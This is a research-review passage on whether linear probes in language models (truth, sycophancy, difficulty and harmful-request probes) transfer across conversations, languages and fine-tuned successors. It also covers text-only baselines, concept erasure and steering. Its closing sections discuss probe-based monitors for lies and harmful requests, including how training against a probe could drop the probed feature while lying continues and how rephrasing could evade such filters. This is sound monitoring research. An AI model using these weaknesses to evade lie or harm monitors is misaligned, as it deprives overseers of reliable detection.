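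They also compared the prompts with sparse autoencoders, which represent an activation as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. On statements about cities, the average features under truthful and deceptive prompts differed most around layers 10 to 15 of the Llama model, while truthful and neutral prompts gave similar features. This shows that the deceptive prompt shifts the activations, but it doesn't show whether the direction between true and false statements rotated.

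### Conversations that reverse a factuality probe

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, applied one probe unchanged in different contexts. They wrote yes/no questions, half with "yes" as the factual answer, and recorded Gemma 3 27B's activations as it processed each possible answer. They trained a logistic probe to separate factual from non-factual answers to general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum.

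They measured transfer by a margin, the probe's score for the factual answer minus its score for the non-factual answer, summed over questions. A negative margin means that the probe gives the non-factual answers higher scores overall.

Lampinen and colleagues first told the model that it was opposite day and showed it two questions with wrong answers. Within three exchanges, the probe's margin on held-out science questions became negative. A probe for ethical and unethical answers reversed in the same way. The model's answers also changed, from 99.0% correct to 11.8%, so the probe might have been detecting which answer suited the context. To rule this out, they trained a new probe on questions with and without the opposite-day prompt, the same remedy as training a truth probe on both affirmative and negated statements.

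The new probe still reversed in longer conversations. They replayed a published conversation about whether the model is conscious, and another in which the model talks about chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. On general questions, the margin stayed about the same. On questions related to the conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?", it became negative. The model's answers followed the same pattern. Its accuracy on general questions was still 95.0% after the chakra conversation, but its accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 77.8% to 0%. (Labels for questions about consciousness are open to dispute, which is why Lampinen and colleagues added the chakra conversation.)

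It is harder to say whether the model now represents the chakra claims as true. In both conversations the probe's ranking changed together with the model's answers, so the probe could still be tracking what the model would say in its current role. Lampinen and colleagues favour this interpretation, and other results support it. When two copies of a model argued for and against being conscious, the margin went back and forth with the side the model was playing. It changed much less after science-fiction stories that the model had supposedly written at the user's request. Replaying a conversation had a similar effect to holding a new one, so the model didn't need to have produced the text itself.

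The stability on general questions is partly due to how Lampinen and colleagues chose the layer. They chose it by how well the probe worked on held-out general questions, including in the conversations under test, which favours layers where these questions keep their ranking. This choice doesn't explain the reversal on related questions, and a separate analysis found similar effects throughout the later layers. The reversals were somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter model and almost absent in the 4-billion one. The evidence comes from few conversations because each needs its own set of questions.

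The general questions are a poor safety check for monitoring. Someone who tested the probe on general science questions during the chakra conversation would find that it still worked and miss that it ranked answers about the conversation's subject backwards.

### Difficulty probes in 21 languages

Translation allows a cleaner comparison than most changes of dataset, because the content stays the same. *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models* (Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues, 2026) used about 4,000 American competition maths problems with difficulty scores based on how often people solved them. The researchers had GPT-5.1 translate the problems into 20 other languages. For each language and layer, they trained a linear probe to predict difficulty from the activation at the last token of the prompt, then tested it on new problems in all 21 languages.

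The performance measure was Spearman correlation, which compares the predicted and actual difficulty rankings. With the best layer for each pair of languages, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.822 within a language and 0.783 between languages, but the best layers for the two kinds of test were far apart. The table gives the mean best layer for each kind of test and the correlation lost by using the layer that suits the other kind.

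| Model | Number of layers | Best layer, same language | Best layer, other languages | Loss on same language at the transfer layer | Loss on other languages at the same-language layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 30.05 | 15.67 | 0.014 | 0.177 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | 22.62 | 9.07 | 0.010 | 0.192 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 12.05 | 6.11 | 0.007 | 0.055 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | 14.29 | 8.59 | 0.015 | 0.114 |

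Choosing the Llama 3.1 8B layer by its score within one language would give a correlation of about 0.61 on other languages, compared with 0.78 at the best layers. Choosing the layer by transfer instead lowers the probe's score in its own language by only 0.014. A small advantage on the source language is therefore a bad reason to choose between two layers that score about the same there.

Civelli and colleagues interpret the results as showing that the model first forms a language-independent estimate of difficulty and later makes it language-specific. The loss of transfer in later layers supports part of this interpretation. The evidence that later layers refine the estimate is weaker, because the gains are about 0.01 and the team chose the best layers by test score, which favours layers that scored slightly higher by chance. Calling the direction "shared" also goes beyond the evidence,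 because they don't report cosines between the probes. Late probes could transfer badly because the class gap rotates or because the noise changes.

Translation preserves numerals and formulas, and a long or notation-heavy problem tends to remain so in Swahili. Some of the transfer may come from these features, and the study has no text-only baseline to measure how much.

Grammaticality probes also transfer between languages to some extent. Li and Kim trained probes on English sentences and tested them on German, French, Russian, Hebrew and Mandarin in five models. Compared with probes trained on other datasets in the test language, the share of successful probes fell only slightly in the two Llama models but drastically in OLMo-7B and Qwen3-4B. They used only the last hidden layer. If grammaticality behaves like difficulty, probes at that layer transfer poorly between languages, and probes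 at earlier layers might have transferred better.

### From a base model to its successors

Developers train a base model to predict text and then train successors from it, such as chat models. Reusing the base model's probe on its successors would avoid collecting labels and training a new probe for each release. Marios Tsatsos tested this in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, using probes for harmful requests in four base models and two successors of each. One successor was the developer's own instruction-tuned chat model. The other was a distilled model, which DeepSeek made by training the base model on 800,000 examples curated with its stronger reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1.

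Tsatsos trained the probe on the 450 prompts of XSTest, of which 250 are safe and 200 unsafe. The safe prompts deliberately contain alarming words. For example, one asks how to kill a Python process, and the matching unsafe prompt asks how to kill a person. Tsatsos paired each type of safe prompt with its unsafe counterpart to form eight groups, then trained on seven and tested on the eighth. The probe was a logistic regression on the average activation over the last eight tokens. For transfer, Tsatsos kept the probe's weights and standardisation constants from the base model unchanged.

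Tsatsos also measured the angle between the base model's safety direction and its successor's, where the safety direction is the difference between the mean unsafe and mean safe activations. The last column shows the share of the successor's class separation that the transferred probe kept, with the share expected from the angle alone in brackets.

| Base model | Successor | Angle | Base probe on base model | Base probe on successor | Successor's own probe | Separation kept (predicted) |
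|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Distilled | 34.9° | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 98% (82%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distilled | 35.1° | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 88% (82%) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Distilled | 31.2° | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 92% (86%) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distilled | 30.5° | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 95% (86%) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Chat | 33.6° | 0.878 | 0.872 | 0.899 | 91% (83%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Chat | 24.2° | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.948 | 90% (91%) |
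| Qwen2.5-14B | Chat | 17.4° | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.951 | 88% (95%) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Chat | 17.1° | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.948 | 99% (96%) |

The directions turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the base probe's AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 when it was applied to a successor model. The angle didn't predict the change in AUROC. Comparing with the base model understates the loss from transfer, because the classes are slightly easier to separate in the successors. The transferred probe had a lower AUROC than a probe trained on the successor in all eight cases, but only by 0.006 to 0.033.

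On the distilled models, the probes kept 6 to 16 percentage points more separation than the cosine rule for round clouds predicts, possibly because part of the rotation lies in directions that the probe's weights ignore. The evidence for this excess is weak, since the intervals are wide for each model and the p-value of 0.035 comes from four numbers. On the chat models, separation was higher than predicted in some cases and lower in others.

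The rotation doesn't seem to be specific to safety. Tsatsos built 38 control directions from labels such as whether a prompt begins with "How" or is longer than the median. Distillation rotated these directions by comparable amounts, and it rotated the prompt-length direction more than the safety direction in every model.

A second test used the probes trained on XSTest to rank 655 toxic OR-Bench prompts against 1,319 harmless ones that only sound harmful. Moving a base model's probe to a successor changed its AUROC by −0.015 to +0.053. The largest gain was on the Qwen2.5-14B chat model, where the base probe rose from 0.702 to 0.755. This was also where it fell furthest short of the successor's own probe, which reached 0.815, although the safety direction had turned by only 17 degrees.

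The value of transferring these probes depends on how much they improve on predictions from the prompt's text alone. On XSTest, the best text-only baseline, a classifier based on short sequences of characters, had an AUROC of 0.728, and the base probes beat it by 0.15 to 0.20. On OR-Bench, the baseline scored 0.640 and the probes scored 0.669 to 0.840, an advantage of 0.03 to 0.20. The probes therefore seem to detect, in part, the appearance of harm.

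Thresholds also transferred worse than rankings between models, as they did between XSTest and OR-Bench. AUROC changed little, but at their default threshold the base probes flagged 38% to 68% of the harmless but alarming OR-Bench prompts on the distilled models, compared with 29% to 42% on the base models.

There are only 450 training prompts, and any two of the eight training sets share six of their seven groups. The eight test results are therefore not independent, and the confidence intervals are too narrow by an unknown amount. Tsatsos relies on agreement across the four model families and on OR-Bench instead. The study also covers only Qwen and Llama models and one distillation recipe. Checkpoints trained by reinforcement learning alone were available, but their activations were almost identical to those of the base models, so they couldn't be used to test whether a probe still works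 after a real change to the model.

### Post-training and sycophantic lies

Ying and colleagues also compared base models with chat models and found that probes transferred less well in the chat models. They trained probes on statements that are true by definition, empirically, logically or in fiction, and tested them on sycophantic lies. The AUROC was 0.74 in both the 70-billion and 8-billion-parameter Llama base models, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the corresponding chat models. The Qwen models showed a similar drop. They conclude that post-training (the further training that turns a base model into a chat model) moves the model's representation of sycophantic lying away from those of other kinds of untruth, which might help explain why chat models are more sycophantic.

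Measured as signal-to-noise, the separation drops from about 0.91 to 0.43 and 0.32, so the chat models keep less than half of an already weak separation. But Ying and colleagues trained and tested each probe within one model and changed the dataset, so they didn't move a probe from a base model to a chat model. Tsatsos changed the model and kept the concept the same.

Both results can hold at once. Suppose noise has standard deviation 1 in every direction, and the gap between true and false statements is (3, 0) in both the base model and the chat model. The gap between sycophantic and honest answers is (0.9, 3) in the base model and (0.4, 3) in the chat model. A truth probe trained on the base model points along (1, 0) and has an AUROC of 0.98 on factual statements in both models. On sycophantic answers, its AUROC is 0.74 in the base model and 0.61 in the chat model. Testing the reused probe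 only on factual statements would miss this drop.

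## What a high transfer score does not show

A high transfer score shows that a probe's direction predicts the labels in both the source and the target. The direction could represent a feature of the wording instead of the concept. Even if it represents the concept, many other directions might have transferred equally well, and the model may not use any of them to produce its answers. Researchers test for each possibility differently.

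### Control tasks and text-only baselines

A flexible probe can learn a task from its training labels even if the activations don't represent the answer. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. A control task gives each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears, so "dog" might always count as a verb. Because the labels are arbitrary, a probe can predict them only by memorising each word's label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If a probe scores 95% on the real task, memorisation may explain much of its success if it also scores 90% on the control task, but probably doesn't if it scores 60%.

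Testing a probe on a dataset with a different vocabulary guards against memorisation, because labels memorised for one set of words don't help the probe classify another. Memorisation is a greater risk when the source and target datasets contain the same words, as the cities and negated cities datasets do.

A control task can't detect a cue that both datasets share. Suppose that in each dataset, a third of the false statements contain the word "not" and no true statement does. A classifier that only checks for "not" then has an AUROC of 0.67 on both. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their machine-written truth datasets may contain spurious features, and the "not" that Gemini added to some false claims is an obvious candidate.

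A text-only transfer baseline measures how much such cues can explain. Researchers train a classifier on the source texts, apply it unchanged to the target texts, and compare its score with the probe's. *How High Is 0.6?* does this for the truth datasets of Marks and Tegmark, using weighted counts of words, word pairs and short runs of characters, without a language model.

Within a single dataset, the text-only classifier's accuracy was close to that of guessing (about 0.50) on most of the eleven sets, including cities (0.46) and claims about companies (0.53). It did a little better on Spanish translations (0.65, on a small test set) and on a collection of varied common claims (0.62). But it scored 0.99 on "larger than" statements and 0.97 on "smaller than" statements. These statements write their numbers as words, so a word pair such as "than fifty" shows the rough size of the second number,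 and a weighted sum of such cues is enough to compare the two numbers. A probe's high accuracy within either of these two datasets is therefore very weak evidence that the model represents truth.

The next table compares text-only classifiers with the published difference-of-means probes on transfer between datasets. All scores are accuracies.

| Trained on | Tested on | Text only | 13B probe | 70B probe |
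|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger than + smaller than | Translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities + negated cities | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| Larger than | Smaller than | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

The first two rows are good evidence that the probes detect more than wording. In the first row, the probe closes (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) = 0.94 of the gap between the text-only score and a perfect score.

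In the last row, the text-only classifier gets every statement wrong because the relative size of the two numbers predicts truth in one dataset and falsehood in the other. This reversal is enough to explain the 13B probe's 0.07, but the 70B probe must have picked up something else as well.

The 0.35 for cities has a different cause. Each negated statement repeats a city and country from the cities data with the label flipped, so a classifier that has memorised "Paris, France" as true gets the negated version wrong. The classifier scored 0.46 on held-out statements, which shows it learned nothing general about cities. A simpler linear version stayed near chance on the negated statements, at 0.47. Marks and Tegmark's design allows the same effect, because they trained on 80% of the city statements and tested on all the negated ones. Memorised pairs could explain part of the 70B probe's 0.37.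 They probably don't explain most of it, since Poulis and colleagues' early-layer probes reversed on negated cities despite being almost perfect on held-out city statements. Testing only on cities left out of training would settle this.

Text-only classifiers can also transfer well. *How High Is 0.6?* trained such classifiers to predict a user's attributes from conversations in which GPT-3.5 played the user, then tested them on conversations in which Llama-2-Chat did. They scored 0.88 for age and 0.90 for socioeconomic status, where chance is 0.25 and 0.33. Without this baseline, a probe that scored 0.9 on the same transfer would look like strong evidence that the model represents the user's attributes.

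Beating a text-only baseline rules out only the cues that the baseline can learn. Word counts miss paraphrases and tone, so a stronger text classifier might score higher. A probe may also track something other than truth that doesn't depend on wording. Marks and Tegmark used only simple, uncontroversial statements, and they note that their probes can't distinguish truth from common belief. The margin over the baseline matters too. Marks and Tegmark's probes beat the baseline by almost 0.5 in the first two rows, whereas Tsatsos's harmful-request probes beat their baseline by at most 0.2.

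### Several directions that all transfer

If a probe beats the text-only baseline by a wide margin, it is tempting to call its weight vector the model's direction for the concept. To find out whether other directions would do as well, researchers delete the probe's direction from the activations and train again. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) does this repeatedly. It trains a probe, scales the weight vector to length 1 to get *u*, and replaces every activation *h* with

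*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *u*)*u*

Deleting the direction *u* sets the score along *u* to zero and leaves everything perpendicular to it unchanged. INLP then trains a new probe on the altered activations, deletes its direction, and repeats the process. The deleted directions are all perpendicular to one another.

The class means can still differ after INLP deletes the best probe's direction, when that direction doesn't point along the gap between the means. In the earlier example with a noise correlation of 0.8, the best probe's direction is (1, −0.8). After it is deleted, a probe along the perpendicular direction, (0.8, 1), still has an AUROC of 0.75.

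LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) removes the whole gap between the class means. It computes each activation's score along the Fisher direction and subtracts the corresponding amount of the vector between the means. No linear classifier can then do better than one that ignores the activations. LEACE does this with the smallest possible average change to the activations.

Ying and colleagues applied INLP in stages. They first trained probes on all their domains together. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on insider trading, and the next four directions were also accurate across the domains. They then deleted directions shared by smaller groups of domains, such as definitional, empirical and fictional statements. (Their counts of shared directions add up to 14 in the main text and 22 in the appendix.) Finally, they trained probes on each domain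 separately, using what was left. Most of these directions were accurate in their own domain and near chance in the others.

So at least five perpendicular directions separate true from false across these domains. A probe could point along any of them, or along many mixtures of them, and still transfer well, so a high transfer score doesn't identify one direction as the model's truth direction. Two probes that both transfer well can have a cosine of zero, even without the quiet entries that caused this in the earlier example.

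Five perpendicular directions that each separate true from false statements don't imply five separate truth features. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction and the class means are 7 apart. The vector between the means can be split equally among five perpendicular directions, and each will have an SNR of 7 / √5 = 3.13 and an AUROC of 0.987, even though the classes differ by only that one vector. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that INLP is not an ideal way to erase a concept, and say they chose it because it produces many accurate perpendicular directions. They also trained their five directions on every domain they tested on, so each could be a mixture of domain-specific features, like the joint truth probe.

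Ying and colleagues used LEACE to look for directions that only some domains share. They erased one kind of truth, retrained probes on the other domains and tested transfer again. The probes fell to chance on the erased domain. They still worked almost perfectly on the domains they were trained on, but they transferred to some other domains and failed completely on others.

Equal transfer scores can depend on different directions. Suppose three domains have class gaps of (3, 3, 0), (3, 0, 3) and (0, 3, 3), with equal noise in every direction. A probe trained on the first domain has an AUROC of 0.93 on each of the other two. If we then erase the gap direction of a fourth domain, (3, 0, 0), we remove the first entry, and a new probe for the first domain has to rely on the second entry alone. Its AUROC rises to 0.98 on the third domain, which has a gap in the second entry, and falls to 0.5 on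 the second domain, which doesn't.

They also fitted a model that divides the activation space into parts, each shared by a particular group of domains. The fit gave the most weight to parts shared by three to six domains. They call this mathematical validation of their hypothesis, which is too strong because the model assumes that shared parts produce transfer and only estimates their sizes. The model also can't represent reversed transfer, since each part can only raise a score above chance. The pattern of selective failures is more convincing than the fitted sizes.

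### Steering and ablation

A probe can read a direction that the model does not use. To test whether the model uses it, researchers change the activations while the model runs and measure how the output changes. Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activations, and ablation removes the component along it, using the same formula as INLP.

In a December 2023 version of their paper, Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-13B a prompt that labelled several Spanish translations as true or false, followed by one more statement for the model to label. While the model processed that statement, they added a probe's direction to the activations at layers 7 to 13 if the statement was false and subtracted it if the statement was true. They scaled the direction so that adding it would move the average false statement to the average true one. They measured the effect on a scale where 0 means no change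 and 1 means that the model labels false statements as true as confidently as it does true statements, or the reverse.

| Training data | Method | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.72 | 1.28 |
| Cities + negated cities | Logistic regression | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Cities + negated cities | Difference of means | 0.95 | 1.41 |
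| Likely text | Logistic regression | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Likely text | Difference of means | 0.61 | 0.60 |

The strongest intervention changed the model's average answer from TRUE with 77% probability to FALSE with 92% probability. The directions came from statements about cities and also worked on statements about translations, so a causal effect can transfer between datasets too. Adding negated statements about cities to the training data strengthened every effect, just as it had improved transfer accuracy.

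The difference-of-means directions had larger effects than the logistic ones in every comparison. Some of a logistic probe's weights only cancel noise. Adding the weight vector (1, −0.8) from the earlier example would lower an activation's second entry, where the classes don't differ. Adding the difference of means moves an activation from one class towards the other. The best direction for classifying activations is generally not the best one for changing them, so a weak steering effect may only mean that the researchers used the direction that classifies best.

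Marks and Tegmark conclude that the model represents more than how probable the text is, because the "likely" directions had smaller effects. For difference of means, though, the likely direction had almost two thirds of the best false-to-true effect, and four fifths in LLaMA-2-13B (0.68 against 0.85). Some overlap is unsurprising because they measured every effect on translations, where true text is also probable. Steering on negated translations, where truth and probability are negatively correlated, would have been a better test.

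Tigges and colleagues tested their sentiment directions on real film reviews, using only those that Pythia-2.8b had classified correctly. They took the direction found by distributed alignment search, which trains a direction to change the model's output, and removed it at every token and layer. The model's preference for the right label over the wrong one shrank by 71%, and its accuracy fell from 100% to 62%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Removing random directions changed both measures by less than 1%.

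Tigges and colleagues also paired reviews of opposite sentiment and swapped only the component along one direction at a single layer of Pythia-1.4b. On toy prompts with adjectives left out of the fitting, the direction from distributed alignment search reversed every prediction. On real reviews it reversed 53.5%, while directions from the other four methods reversed 12% to 17%. These methods had found similar directions in GPT2-small, but here their causal effects differed greatly. For every method, the effect was much smaller on real reviews than on toy prompts. In their limitations, they ask whether they found a universal sentiment direction or only the main component of several directions for different sentiment tasks.

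The result of Ying and colleagues is stronger evidence against assuming that a direction with wide transfer is also the one the model uses. They steered the 8-billion-parameter Llama model at layer 15 and tested it on 1,024 factual questions, each with the correct answer and a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. The domain-specific directions raised the difference between the two answers' log probabilities by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07.

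These effects are small, multiplying the ratio of the right answer's probability to the wrong answer's by 1.05 and 0.93. They grew to about +0.10 and −0.11 on questions where the model strongly favoured the right answer and almost vanished where it favoured the wrong one, so steering reinforced knowledge the model already showed and did not correct its mistakes. The paper also doesn't describe a comparison with random directions of the same length, which matters for effects this small.

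Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a mixture of domain-specific directions, and that only the domain-specific directions affect the output. If a direction of length 1 mixes eight features equally, its component along each is 1 / √8 ≈ 0.35, so steering along it moves the relevant feature about a third as far and also moves the other seven. This explains a weak effect but not a harmful one. The harm may come from the sycophancy component, since steering along the sycophancy direction alone did more damage than steering along the general direction. The questions also test factual knowledge, which favours directions trained on facts.

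### Henry's ablation test

Henry calls the extracted concept directions causal because removing them reduced class separation by 66.3% on average, while removing random directions reduced it by 0.07%. The averages cover 472 combinations of concept and model. Henry excluded cases where removing the concept direction didn't reduce separation, mostly from the GPT-2 family. Counting the 21 missing combinations as zero would lower the average to about 63.5%, and counting them as increases would lower it further.

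Henry removed a direction that separates the class means, then measured class separation at the last layer, defined as the distance between the class means divided by the spread of the activations. Removing exactly the difference of means at one layer brings the gap there to zero by construction, so a large reduction in later layers is not surprising. It is more informative that about a third of the separation remained, because the later layers added some of it back. Henry designed an experiment on behaviour but did not run it, and never measured the model's answers, so the paper limits the ablation results to a claim about reading the concept.

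A probe may still work when separation falls. Ablation reduced separation by 38.6% on average in the Gemma models, but Henry reports that in gemma-2-2b it removed essentially none of the information a probe could decode.

Random directions are also an easy control to beat. A random direction in thousands of dimensions is almost perpendicular to any given vector, so removing it hardly changes anything. Henry found that random directions had less effect in wider models, and therefore doesn't treat the ratio between the two reductions as an effect size. Tigges and colleagues measured the model's answers, but their random controls have the same weakness. A harder control would remove the direction of an unrelated concept, or a direction that accounts for as much of the activations' variance as the concept direction does.

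### Whether a monitor needs a causal direction

These limits may not matter for a probe used to flag lies or harmful requests, because a monitor only has to predict. Like the thermometer in Alain and Bengio's analogy, it can be useful without changing what it measures. Ying and colleagues similarly suggest that general truth directions may be good enough for monitoring even if they are poor for steering.

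The reply is right that a steering test is a bad way to choose a monitor. It would have ruled out Ying and colleagues' general direction, which classified statements well in every domain it was trained on, and it would favour difference-of-means probes even where noise makes them less accurate. Steering effects don't guarantee wide transfer either, as the drop from toy prompts to real reviews showed.

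A probe that detects a feature the model doesn't use is less dependable once the model or its inputs change. Further training can alter or remove that feature without changing the model's answers, so the probe could stop working while the model continued to lie. This is more likely if developers train the model to avoid setting off the probe, because dropping an unused feature may be easier than becoming honest. If the model does use the feature, losing it should change the answers as well. This is an argument, not an experimental result. Tsatsos found that probes mostly still worked after a base model became a chat or distilled model, but didn't test whether the models used those directions. Comparing directions that have a causal effect with equally accurate ones that don't, before and after further training, would show whether probes last longer when the model uses the directions they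 detect.

Even if it doesn't matter whether the model uses the probed direction, a monitor that relies on wording is still a problem. It adds little to a text-only filter, which takes less compute, and a rephrased request may get past both.
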